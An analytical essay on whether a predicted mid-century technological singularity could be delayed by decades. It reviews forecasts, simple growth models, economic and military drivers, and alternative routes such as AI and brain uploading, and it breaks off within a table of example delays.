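# Could a Mid-Century Technological Surge Be Delayed by Decades?

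## The predicted surge and what it means to delay it

The technological singularity is a predicted event in which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and technological change then suddenly becomes much faster. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and science writer, called it the Spike, after the shape it would make on a graph of progress against time. "Singularity" has since acquired so many meanings that this report uses the plainer word "surge". Most writers who predicted a surge expected it by about the middle of this century. Whether something could delay it by several decades is a separate question from whether it will happen at all.

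These predictions rely mainly on three technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, and the kind relevant to a surge could do all such work, including research and engineering, at least as well as people can. Uploading means copying a particular human mind onto a computer. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes three steps: scanning a preserved brain in fine detail, perhaps by slicing it under an array of microscopes; reconstructing the network of neurons from the scans and adding models of how each type of neuron behaves; and running the whole structure on a powerful computer. Molecular nanotechnology is machinery that would build objects molecule by molecule. It would change manufacturing and medicine, and it could also supply much more computing power for AI and uploading. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) does not discuss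 uploading, but it lists other possibilities, including very close links between people and computers and the biological improvement of the human brain.

The argument that these technologies would lead to a surge goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would therefore be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Uploading could also lead to a surge, even if nobody became more intelligent. An uploaded engineer would be software, so copying her would take minutes or hours, while raising and training a new engineer takes decades. Faster computers would also make each copy think faster. Bostrom notes that a very rapid expansion of skilled labour might be enough by itself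 to cause a surge.

Feedback of this kind does not guarantee an explosion. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more effort. For an explosion to happen, intelligence has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and keep doing so for long enough to matter.

### Speed, superhuman minds and the limits of prediction

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and sorts them into three main groups, a grouping Sandberg credits to Bostrom. The first group defines it as accelerating change, in which technology improves exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the most widely read of the forecasters, belongs to this group. The second group, which includes Good, defines it as the arrival of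 intelligence above the human level through an intelligence explosion. The third defines it as a prediction horizon, a point past which nobody today can foresee anything useful. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong makes much the same division, credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and puts Vinge among those who stress the horizon.

Vinge is harder to classify. He wrote that science-fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) he compared our view of life after the event to a flatworm's view of opera. But he also wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the event. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

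That remark shows that rapid technological progress and superhuman intelligence can occur separately. Technology could improve very fast for a while with nothing smarter than a human behind it. Machines could also overtake people without any rise in the rate of progress, as a small model from Sandberg shows. In the model, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, where t is time. Suppose people notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so that the machine's apparent intelligence is something like the exponential of a + bt. They will then see almost no change for years, followed by a startling jump as the machine crosses the human range.

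For a question about delay, it is useful to define a surge by both speed and cause, as a sudden, very large rise in the rate of technological change brought about by greater-than-human intelligence. This definition leaves out the prediction horizon. How far ahead people can see depends on their forecasting skill as well as on the technology, and it is hard to know what it would mean for such a horizon to arrive thirty years late.

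Scholars still argue over the idea. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, describes the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in history, after which the human future depends largely on how people deal with artificial agents. He lists Good, Bostrom, David Chalmers and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have defended it or a similar idea. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) no longer use the word "singularity" much. This makes forecasts awkward to compare, because the older ones give a date for the surge while the newer ones mostly give a date for human-level AI.

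### The dates

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge gave specific dates because AI enthusiasts had already spent three decades promising results within thirty years. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, or by about 2033. In 2000, Broderick gave the date as "2030 (or 2050 at latest)".

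Kurzweil predicts the surge for 2045 by extending exponential trends in computing, communications and biotechnology. Bostrom points out that this surge is more gradual than Vinge's, a steadily accelerating advance with no overnight transformation. He also doubts the method, because Kurzweil's trends come from fields that happen to be moving fast, and a measure that included slower fields would rise much less steeply.

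The newest forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different things. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the results of a survey of its expert panel that spring. The survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Combining the experts' median probability with their median date gives, very roughly, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is much lower than a casual reader would infer from "AGI in 2050".

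In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, gave much earlier dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weakly general system must pass a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. The criteria for the general system are stricter and include a physical task, assembling a model car. Neither set of criteria comes close to requiring AI to outperform leading professionals in every office job, which probably explains part of the gap between Metaculus and the expert panel.

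The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its expectations on trends in what AI systems can do. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that AI "time horizons" double every 4 to 4.5 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that pace, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in less than four years. The dispute is over whether the pace will hold, and even if it does, the trend alone does not give a date for a surge.

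One could reasonably give the earlier dates somewhat more weight than the panel's median does. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But Good and the enthusiasts Vinge was trying not to imitate set their dates too early. The newer forecasts also all stop at AI of roughly human ability. For a surge, such systems must then speed up technology as a whole, and that step could take months or a long time.

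### Delay, halt and plateau

A delay means the surge still comes, but at least two or three decades later than it would have without some barrier. A barrier can be anything that holds up the technology: difficulty, missing inputs, lack of demand, prohibition or disaster. A halt means the surge never comes, because development ends or levels off for good. Technology then stays at roughly one level, which is called a plateau. A stagnation is a long period of little or no advance that eventually ends, so it causes a delay.

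People living through a stagnation may have no way of telling it from a plateau. Vinge sketched such a period in 2007 under the name "Age of Failed Dreams". Nobody works out how to write the software for machine intelligence, and large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for more powerful hardware because they cannot exploit what they have. Manufacturers slow down, and the regular improvement of computer chips ends although physics would have allowed more. By 2040 elderly enthusiasts are wandering about asking where the Singularity went. They could be thirty years short of it or it could be gone forever, and the evidence in front of them would look the same. (Vinge still regarded the surge as the most likely outcome for the near future, catastrophes aside.)

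A delay can have different causes from a permanent halt, however. Bostrom considers what could hold technology permanently at a level not far above today's, and his answers suggest how much easier a delay is to bring about. If progress requires a great many hard but manageable steps, it will take a long time, which is an argument for a delay. Difficulty would produce a halt only if every way forward depended on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could develop by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. Similarly, a decision to stop would produce a permanent plateau only if it bound every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. To produce a delay, it would have to hold for a few decades. That is still politically demanding, but people have kept institutions going that long many times.

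A surge may be delayed because researchers fail to invent the technology on time, or because people make little use of it once it exists. Bostrom is explicit that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in any particular way, or at all. A surge is a change in the general pace of technology, so one machine in a laboratory is not enough. Suppose a team uploads its first human brain in 2045 and the copy fills an entire supercomputer. The explosive growth in the number of uploads that Bostrom describes depends on having enough computing hardware, or factories that can build it quickly. Without either, the surge would be delayed until factories had built enough hardware, even though uploading was already possible. A government that allowed the research but forbade the copying would have much the same effect.

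### Later than what?

The length of a delay depends on when the surge would otherwise have come. If it arrives in 2070, the delay is 35 years from a date of 2035 but only 20 years from 2050, barely enough to count as a delay of decades. The forecasts above imply an even wider range of delays.

| Baseline | Date taken from it | Delay if the surge comes in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 2028 | 42 years |
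| Vinge, end of his range | 2030 | 40 years |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2032 | 38 years |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | 25 years |
| Broderick, latest date | 2050 | 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert median | 2050 | 20 years |

The delays in the rows for Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute are based on the surge starting as soon as general AI arrives. If the surge would have started ten years after that anyway, each of those delays is ten years shorter.

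Using forecasts this way has a deeper problem, because a delay is relative to what would have happened without the barrier, and a forecast is only somebody's estimate of that. Good's machine did not appear by 2000, but nobody concludes that something delayed it, because he misjudged how hard the problem was. Forecasters also build barriers into their dates. A panelist who answers 2050 has presumably allowed for some dead ends, shortages and regulation, and the barriers she expected cannot make the surge later than she forecast.

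We can, in principle, judge a delay caused by a ban or a war by imagining the same world without the ban or war. Difficulty allows no such comparison because it is part of the problem itself, so "delayed by difficulty" can only sensibly mean that the work proves much harder than the forecaster assumed. Anyone who claims a delay of decades should therefore state the baseline and the barriers it already includes.

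The surge's arrival may be hard to date, but this is a smaller worry. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. An uncertainty of a few years matters little when the gap is thirty years.

A little arithmetic helps with a related matter, namely how long a barrier has to last. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge:

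dX/dt = gX^φ

X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant that sets the pace, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, so the doubling time is constant and no date on the curve stands out. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. The infinity need not be taken literally. Sandberg argues that such a model can fit events well enough until other factors take over, and that the date then marks the approach of some abrupt change.

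Suppose φ is 2, X starts at 1, and g is 0.04 a year. X then reaches infinity after 1/g years, or 25 years. A barrier that permanently halves g moves the date to 50 years from now, a delay of 25 years. But a barrier that halves g for only twenty years delays the date by ten, because half of the usual progress still happens during that time. The halving has to last forty years to cause a twenty-year delay. A complete stop delays the date by exactly as long as the stop lasts. The same holds for any φ above 1, so within this model a partial slowdown has to last a long time to delay the surge much.

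The model is crude and probably overestimates delays, because it doesn't allow for catching up. If a ban held back AI software while chips kept getting cheaper, researchers would resume after the ban with much better hardware and might quickly recover part of the lost time. The model also assumes that no knowledge is lost, however, and a disaster that destroyed knowledge would lengthen the delay.

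### Whether a delay has to end

The case that a delay would eventually end rests largely on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The reasoning is that the path research takes in the short run affects when people gain a capability but not whether they do. If nobody funds the direct route to a technology, people may reach the same capability by an indirect one, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

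Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture must be true, and he gives two ways it could be false. Physical law and the available materials might permit a capability that is too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or an important capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. If research effectively ceases, the conjecture is not false, but it implies nothing about what people will achieve.

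None of this limits how long a delay could last. The conjecture amounts to a claim that people will eventually have every important capability, with no latest date. Superhuman AI in 2045 would satisfy it, and so would superhuman AI in the year 12045. Even a worldwide stop to research for two centuries would be consistent with it, as long as the work started again afterwards. Bostrom asks those who doubt that some technology will ever exist whether they really mean not in 50 years, not in 200 and not in 10,000. That is a good question for someone who predicts a permanent halt, but someone who predicts a fifty-year delay can agree with everything Bostrom says.

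The conjecture also does not imply a surge, because it covers which capabilities are reached, and a surge depends on how quickly they are reached. Bostrom separates the claim that a transformation will be sudden from the claim that it will be soon, and he draws a slow, incremental climb beside the steep one. If people reached superhuman intelligence by many small steps over several centuries, they would gain every capability on the list without a surge. That outcome is neither a delay nor a halt, so it is easy to overlook when the argument is about those two.

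Vinge went further than Bostrom, writing in 1993, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Such competition would work against a long delay as well as a halt, at least if people were imposing it deliberately. It would do much less to overcome technical difficulty, and Vinge accepted that the surge might never come if the brain turned out to compute far more than most experts believed.

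In 2000, Broderick drew up his own list of ways in which the surge might fail. He thought that something might delay it but that almost certainly nothing would halt it. The completion conjecture alone does not justify his "almost certainly", which also requires that research continue, that at least one of the technologies be within human reach, and that the change be fast once it starts. His claim that something might delay the surge does not depend on these conditions, but he does not say how many years the delay might last.

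## What drives the technologies forward

People who think that nothing could halt the surge usually point to forces that keep research going whatever one government, company or inventor decides. The main ones are profit, rivalry, spillovers from one field to another, the tendency of several people to invent the same thing, and the way new techniques take over from exhausted ones. Together they support an argument that goes roughly like this:

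1. Each step towards greater-than-human intelligence brings profit or power to whoever takes it.
2. Many firms and states compete, so if one declines to take a step, another will take it.
3. No single inventor, technique or field is indispensable, because others can supply what is missing.
4. At least one way of building greater-than-human intelligence is within human reach.
5. Therefore, as long as research and competition continue, the surge will come.

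Like Bostrom's completion conjecture, the conclusion includes no date. The forces can be real and still work too slowly to prevent a delay of decades. To rule out such a delay, we need the further claim that they work quickly enough for a replacement to appear within a few years when a project fails or a government bans it.

### Profit at every step

A company can help bring about a technological surge without intending to. For example, it might sell a program that transcribes speech, use the income to develop one that answers letters, and use the income from that to develop one that writes software. An investor who wants her money back in five years will not fund a forty-year project, but she may fund one five-year stage of it, and other investors may fund the rest.

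AI companies now attract very large sums of money. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a total that the *Financial Times* compiled after the companies' first-quarter results: about $725 billion of planned capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Not all of this spending goes on AI. In August, Fortune reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had announced revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July, 106% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of that revenue.

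Confirmed figures for the AI developers themselves are scarcer. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News in 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, said revenue and usage grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a pace that would multiply them about 80-fold over a year, the French site Clubic reported in May; the company had planned for tenfold growth.

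The largest revenue figures for 2026 lack such confirmation. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the figure. The Business Times had reported over $40 billion in mid-August, so either revenue rose sharply in under seven weeks or the two figures measure different things. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

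Even if those reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, while four other firms plan to spend $725 billion. The comparison is rough, because the four also earn income from AI and use their data centres for much besides AI. Still, it suggests that a good part of the spending is a bet on later steps that income from the earlier steps does not yet cover. Customers' gains are also uneven. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Expected profit can drive research as strongly as actual profit, but only while investors continue to expect it.

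Broderick reports the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford's objection that people often pass over feasible projects because they are expensive and few people find them attractive. Crewed Moon landings, for example, stopped in 1972. Broderick still held that almost certainly nothing would halt the surge. The best reply on his side is that nobody has to buy the surge as a single project. Software that does half of an office worker's job is already worth buying, whereas a Moon landing is worth little until the crew lands.

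That reply works well for AI but badly for uploading. A partial scan of a mouse brain has scientific value, and some of the methods may help medicine, but it has no obvious mass market. If developing uploading requires long, expensive work that yields nothing to sell, Blackford's objection applies in full. It would also apply to AI if the next improvement ever cost far more than customers would pay for it.

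### Rivalry between firms and states

Companies keep developing these technologies to make a profit and to avoid losing out to rivals. If one AI developer holds back a product, its customers can go to another. Vinge applied the same reasoning to armies as well as firms when he argued that a ban would only let someone else develop the technology first.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism behind this, which he called military–economic adaptationism. In his account, some societies adopt a powerful technology, whether through foresight, greed or accident, and become richer and stronger. They then conquer their neighbours, outcompete them or frighten them into copying. As this repeats, only societies with the technology remain, which makes history look as if it could have gone only one way. This can happen even if nobody wants the technology for its own sake. Bertram,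 in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had earlier made a similar argument in Marxist terms, that a higher level of technology raises a state's or a culture's chance of surviving.

There is some direct evidence for the effect of rivalry. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, start from the fact that new technology almost always meets resistance. Established industries lobby against it, workers fear for their jobs, and governments respond with restrictive rules. One estimate they cite attributes half of the observed variation in how technologies spread to lobbying. Giving in to such pressure is more dangerous for a government that fears its rivals than for one that feels safe. In 1931 Stalin declared that his country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten.

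Milner and Solstad tested whether rivalry between states speeds up the adoption of technology, using data on how quickly nearly 160 countries took up twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about two centuries. Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. So rivalry matters, but its strength varies, and the pressure would drop if one state became dominant. The study also concerns adoption, which for most countries means importing what others have invented, while a surge depends on the few countries at the frontier, which have to invent the technology themselves.

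Pressure from rivals does not guarantee that a state will respond, either. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed, although both faced much stronger Western powers. On Dafoe's account, a failure like China's need not matter in the long run, because other states keep developing the technology and the laggard eventually copies them or suffers for it.

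The long run can mean centuries, however. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) recorded the presence or absence of 46 military technologies in 373 societies, covering almost 10,000 years before industrialisation. World population, closeness to the trade routes across Eurasia, and the arrival of iron-working and horse-riding all predicted progress. The size of a particular state and the sophistication of its government made no great difference. Dafoe's mechanism would produce this pattern, since one state's decision counts for little if its neighbours decide otherwise. But the study sampled each region once a century, and the spread it describes as rapid took centuries, so a delay of fifty years would barely show up in its data. Competition is much faster now, and AI companies often match one another's products within months, but evidence from the distant past cannot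 show that it is fast enough to prevent a delay of decades.

Military rivalry affects more than weapons. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that the deepest military effects of technology probably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. If they are right, a state that cared only about its army would still have reason to build up AI throughout its economy.

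Many historians and sociologists reject the idea that competition dictates what people build. David Noble gave a well-known counterexample in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. With record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist making a part by hand, then repeated the movements. With numerical control, programmers wrote the instructions away from the shop floor. Noble argued that numerical control won largely because the Air Force paid for it and managers wanted to take control away from machinists. Everyday life and politics can also lead citizens to see some technologies as unavoidable (Dotson 2015), and people who see a technology that way are unlikely to try to avoid it.

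Dafoe argues that both sides can be right at different scales. People chose between two kinds of machine tool, but either would have automated the work. The disagreement about the surge is then over which scale applies to greater-than-human intelligence. If it is a general source of power, as automation was, competition will push states towards it. If it is one design among several, and narrower programs could give a state nearly the same wealth and security, societies have a real choice about whether to build it. General intelligence seems to me harder to forgo than narrower programs, because its advantages would extend to almost every kind of work, but that does not determine when it arrives. Even Bostrom, who thinks it plausible that people will eventually obtain every important capability, allows that in a re-run of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different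 time, or not at all.

### Spillovers between fields

A technology can also advance because of work done for other purposes. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report sponsored by the US government on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They expected the four fields to share more and more of their tools and concepts, so that an advance in one would speed up the others.

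Protein structure prediction is a good example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know that shape to understand what the protein does. Cheaper computing first helped with sequencing genomes, because sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments that a computer has to fit together. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 by 2020. Genes specify the order of amino acids in proteins, so cheap sequencing filled databases with protein sequences from many species.

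The AI company DeepMind used those databases to build AlphaFold 2, a program that in 2020 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Two positions in a protein chain that tend to change together from species to species often lie close together in the folded protein, and the program used such patterns. It also ran on chips designed for AI, which were developed in a different part of the computer industry.

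These advances needed new inventions and laboratory work as well as cheap computing. After about 2007, the cost of sequencing fell much faster than the cost of computing because companies introduced new machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once. AlphaFold 2 also learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, which biologists had worked out over half a century, mostly by shining X-rays through protein crystals. Faster computers in 1990 could not have replaced the laboratory work still to be done, and the slowest step in a chain of spillovers limits the pace of the whole chain.

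The 2002 report was too optimistic about speed. It listed achievements that the right decisions and investments could bring within twenty years, including fast, direct connections between brains and machines that would transform factory work. Twenty years later, a small number of patients had brain implants of this kind, and factories worked much as before.

Turchin and colleagues describe a simple model of technological growth that includes spillovers:

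dT/dt = kNT

T is the level of technology, k is a constant, and N is the world's population, which stands in for the number of potential inventors. T appears on the right-hand side because existing technology gives inventors more to build on. If N stays the same, this is Sandberg's equation with φ equal to 1, so spillovers alone produce steady exponential growth but no surge. Growth speeds up only if the number of inventors also rises. That number could rise very quickly once machines can invent, but spillovers must first advance technology to that point.

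### Independent discovery

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone a few hours ahead of his competitor Elisha Gray. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reprints the story from an essay by Brian Potter, who also notes that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. Without Bell, the world would apparently have had the telephone at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 similar cases and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. *Social Change*, an analysis of Ogburn's theory, explains that the existing culture supplies everybody with the materials and concepts from which an inventor works.

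*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that Robert Merton, another sociologist, had found 261 examples by 1961. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton went further, concluding that independent discovery by several people was the rule and that discoveries with a single author were what needed explaining. In his view, a single author had usually just finished before the others. As evidence, he pointed to scientists' anxiety about priority, since they would hardly worry about coming first if they thought nobody else was close.

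Lists of examples cannot show how common such cases are, because they leave out every invention that only one person made. Nobody can list the inventions that no one ever made, although there may be many. Hindsight adds to the problem, because people who look back on a string of coincidences that led to a discovery tend to conclude that it was "in the air", as The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* points out.

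To get a rate, one has to count all the ideas in some field and see how many have more than one discoverer. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects several attempts:

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 academics surveyed in 1966 | about 2.5% (Clancy's estimate from their answers) |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
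| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patent applications, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |

Clancy works out what these low rates would mean if the first discoverer dropped out. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2% to 3% in any year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). The average wait would be 33 to 50 years, so losing one discoverer could delay that idea for decades.

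Such waits occurred during the Cold War, when American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation and results on one side could remain unknown on the other for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved around 1990, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on problems of that type.

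The average idea is a poor guide to AI, though, because most papers interest only a few people, while everyone in the field can see the value of human-level AI. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. If ten laboratories each had a 10% chance a year of finding some missing idea, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would find it within a year. The average wait would be about a year and a half, so no single laboratory's failure would matter much.

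That calculation assumes that the laboratories' chances are independent. If all ten follow the same approach and it leads to a dead end, they will all get stuck, and ten more laboratories with the same approach would hardly help. Independent discovery protects a field against the loss of particular people or firms, but far less against a mistake that everyone shares.

### One technique after another

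Any single technique eventually runs out of room for improvement. It usually gets better slowly at first, while people learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears some limit, so a graph of its performance looks like a stretched S. The standard formula for such a curve is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here x is performance, r is the early rate of growth and K is the limit. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

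Kurzweil argues that this does not stop overall progress, because a new technique takes over when the old one levels off. Computers have used electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits in turn, and computing power per dollar rose throughout. There is a sound economic reason to expect something like this. While the old technique is still improving fast, a new one is hard to bring up to its level, and investors have little reason to support it. Once the old technique stalls, they stand to gain much more from a replacement.

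But the prospect of a reward cannot make a replacement physically possible or ensure that it arrives on time. Suppose each technique provides twenty years of progress and its successor normally appears just as it runs out. If one successor is fifteen years late, everything after it comes fifteen years later. Two such delays would put off the surge by thirty years. Kurzweil's main example also comes from a field where successors kept arriving, so it provides little evidence of how often they fail to. In passenger aviation, for example, jets took over from propellers, but nothing faster has permanently replaced them.

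AI also had a long gap between the invention of a technique and its widespread use. In the 1980s companies sold "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, but the boom collapsed towards the end of the decade because the rules were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar cases. Artificial neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples, already existed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of how to train them in 1986, but they became the dominant technique only after 2012, when a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

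AI progressed in the meantime, and a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997. But it took about 25 years for neural networks to get the cheap computing, large datasets and better methods they needed. The money now going into AI could shorten a similar delay if chips or data were lacking, because money can buy more of both, but it would help much less if every laboratory had overlooked a necessary idea.

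## Why one blocked route may not delay the surge

Even if every AI laboratory lacked the same necessary idea, another technology could still lead to greater-than-human intelligence and so to the surge. Anyone who predicts a long delay therefore has to say what would hold up each route, or name something that all of them need.

### The candidate routes

In 2000 Broderick listed several ways the surge might come about. AI might reach human level and then improve itself. Computers might boost people's abilities directly, or combine with neuroscience to make uploading possible. The internet might let groups of people think together much more effectively. Nanotechnology might lead to machines that build almost anything, and genetics might lead to biologically enhanced people.

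Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly describes five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (the technical name for uploading), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom thinks the number of paths should make us more confident that people will eventually reach superintelligence, because if one path fails they can try another. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a 2014 summary of part of the book for an online reading group, objected that there aren't really many paths and that they aren't independent. The commenter is largely right about the number, because some of the paths turn out to be versions of others.

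Brain–computer interfaces are the clearest case. The eye already takes in nearly 10 million bits a second, but people are slow to make sense of the information. Bostrom argues that to think much better, a person would need an upgrade to almost the whole brain, and that a device able to do the brain's work that well would itself be a general AI, which wouldn't need to be implanted. He makes a similar argument about the idea that the internet might "wake up". Programmers might improve search, data formats and software agents for years until one last ingredient turned the whole system into a superhuman mind, but that system would also be an AI. Organisations can also improve, through better education or better ways of pooling judgments, though slowly.

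Nanotechnology does not by itself increase intelligence. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom said that nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still face huge design problems.

Biological enhancement is a separate route, since it depends on genetics and on children growing up. Bostrom thinks it could produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, but not nearly as abruptly as machines could. Its greatest effect might be indirect, by producing a generation of exceptionally able scientists who would make faster progress on AI.

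That leaves two routes that could plausibly cause a sudden surge, AI and uploading, with biological enhancement as a slower third. AI can be created in several ways. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes writing the program directly, letting a system learn, and evolving a population of programs by variation and selection. If one method fails, the others may still work, but they are not equally good substitutes. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another of the group's summaries, Bostrom roughly calculated that re-running something like natural evolution on computers would cost too much for about a century, unless researchers found a more efficient way.

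### Uploading as a fallback for AI

Bostrom's 1998 comment also considers what would happen if AI software proved very hard to write. He guessed that, once the hardware was good enough, researchers would succeed fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. If they did not, people could upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed, so the first superintelligences might be uploads. The surge would be delayed only if uploading failed too, and only until somebody solved one of the two problems.

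The argument works because the two routes need different kinds of knowledge. A programmer building a mind has to know or discover how to produce intelligence, while someone copying a brain has to reproduce its parts accurately but may not need to understand what they do together. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, Bostrom says that uploading would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Chalmers similarly says, in his reply to critics of his 2010 paper, that researchers could copy the brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards by experimenting on the copy.

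There are two reasons for caution about uploading as a fallback. First, Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Someone would still have to speed the copies up, run them in large groups or modify them, although the uploads could help with that. Second, AI researchers have not expected much from uploading. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Uploading got 0% among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors and 46% among people at conferences on general AI. But the survey did not ask which approaches would contribute most if the main one failed, which is the only case where a fallback matters.

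The fallback might also work before anyone uploads a person. Bostrom expects that attempts at uploading would probably lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a particular brain. If AI had stalled because researchers were missing an idea, they might find it in brain scans.

### The slowest requirement and the earliest route

Two rules describe how routes and barriers fit together. A route is ready when its slowest requirement is met, and the surge comes with the earliest ready route. In symbols,

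date of surge = min over routes (max over that route's requirements)

The dates in this example are invented. AI needs chips, which arrive in 2035, and software, which arrives in 2045. Uploading needs more powerful chips, which arrive in 2050, and good enough brain scanning, which arrives in 2060. AI is therefore ready in 2045 and uploading in 2060, so the surge comes in 2045.

| What comes 30 years late | AI ready | Uploading ready | Surge | Delay |
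|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2045 | 2060 | 2045 | none |
| Software | 2075 | 2060 | 2060 | 15 years |
| Scanning | 2045 | 2090 | 2045 | none |
| Software and scanning | 2075 | 2090 | 2075 | 30 years |
| All chips | 2065 | 2080 | 2065 | 20 years |
| All chips and software | 2075 | 2080 | 2075 | 30 years |

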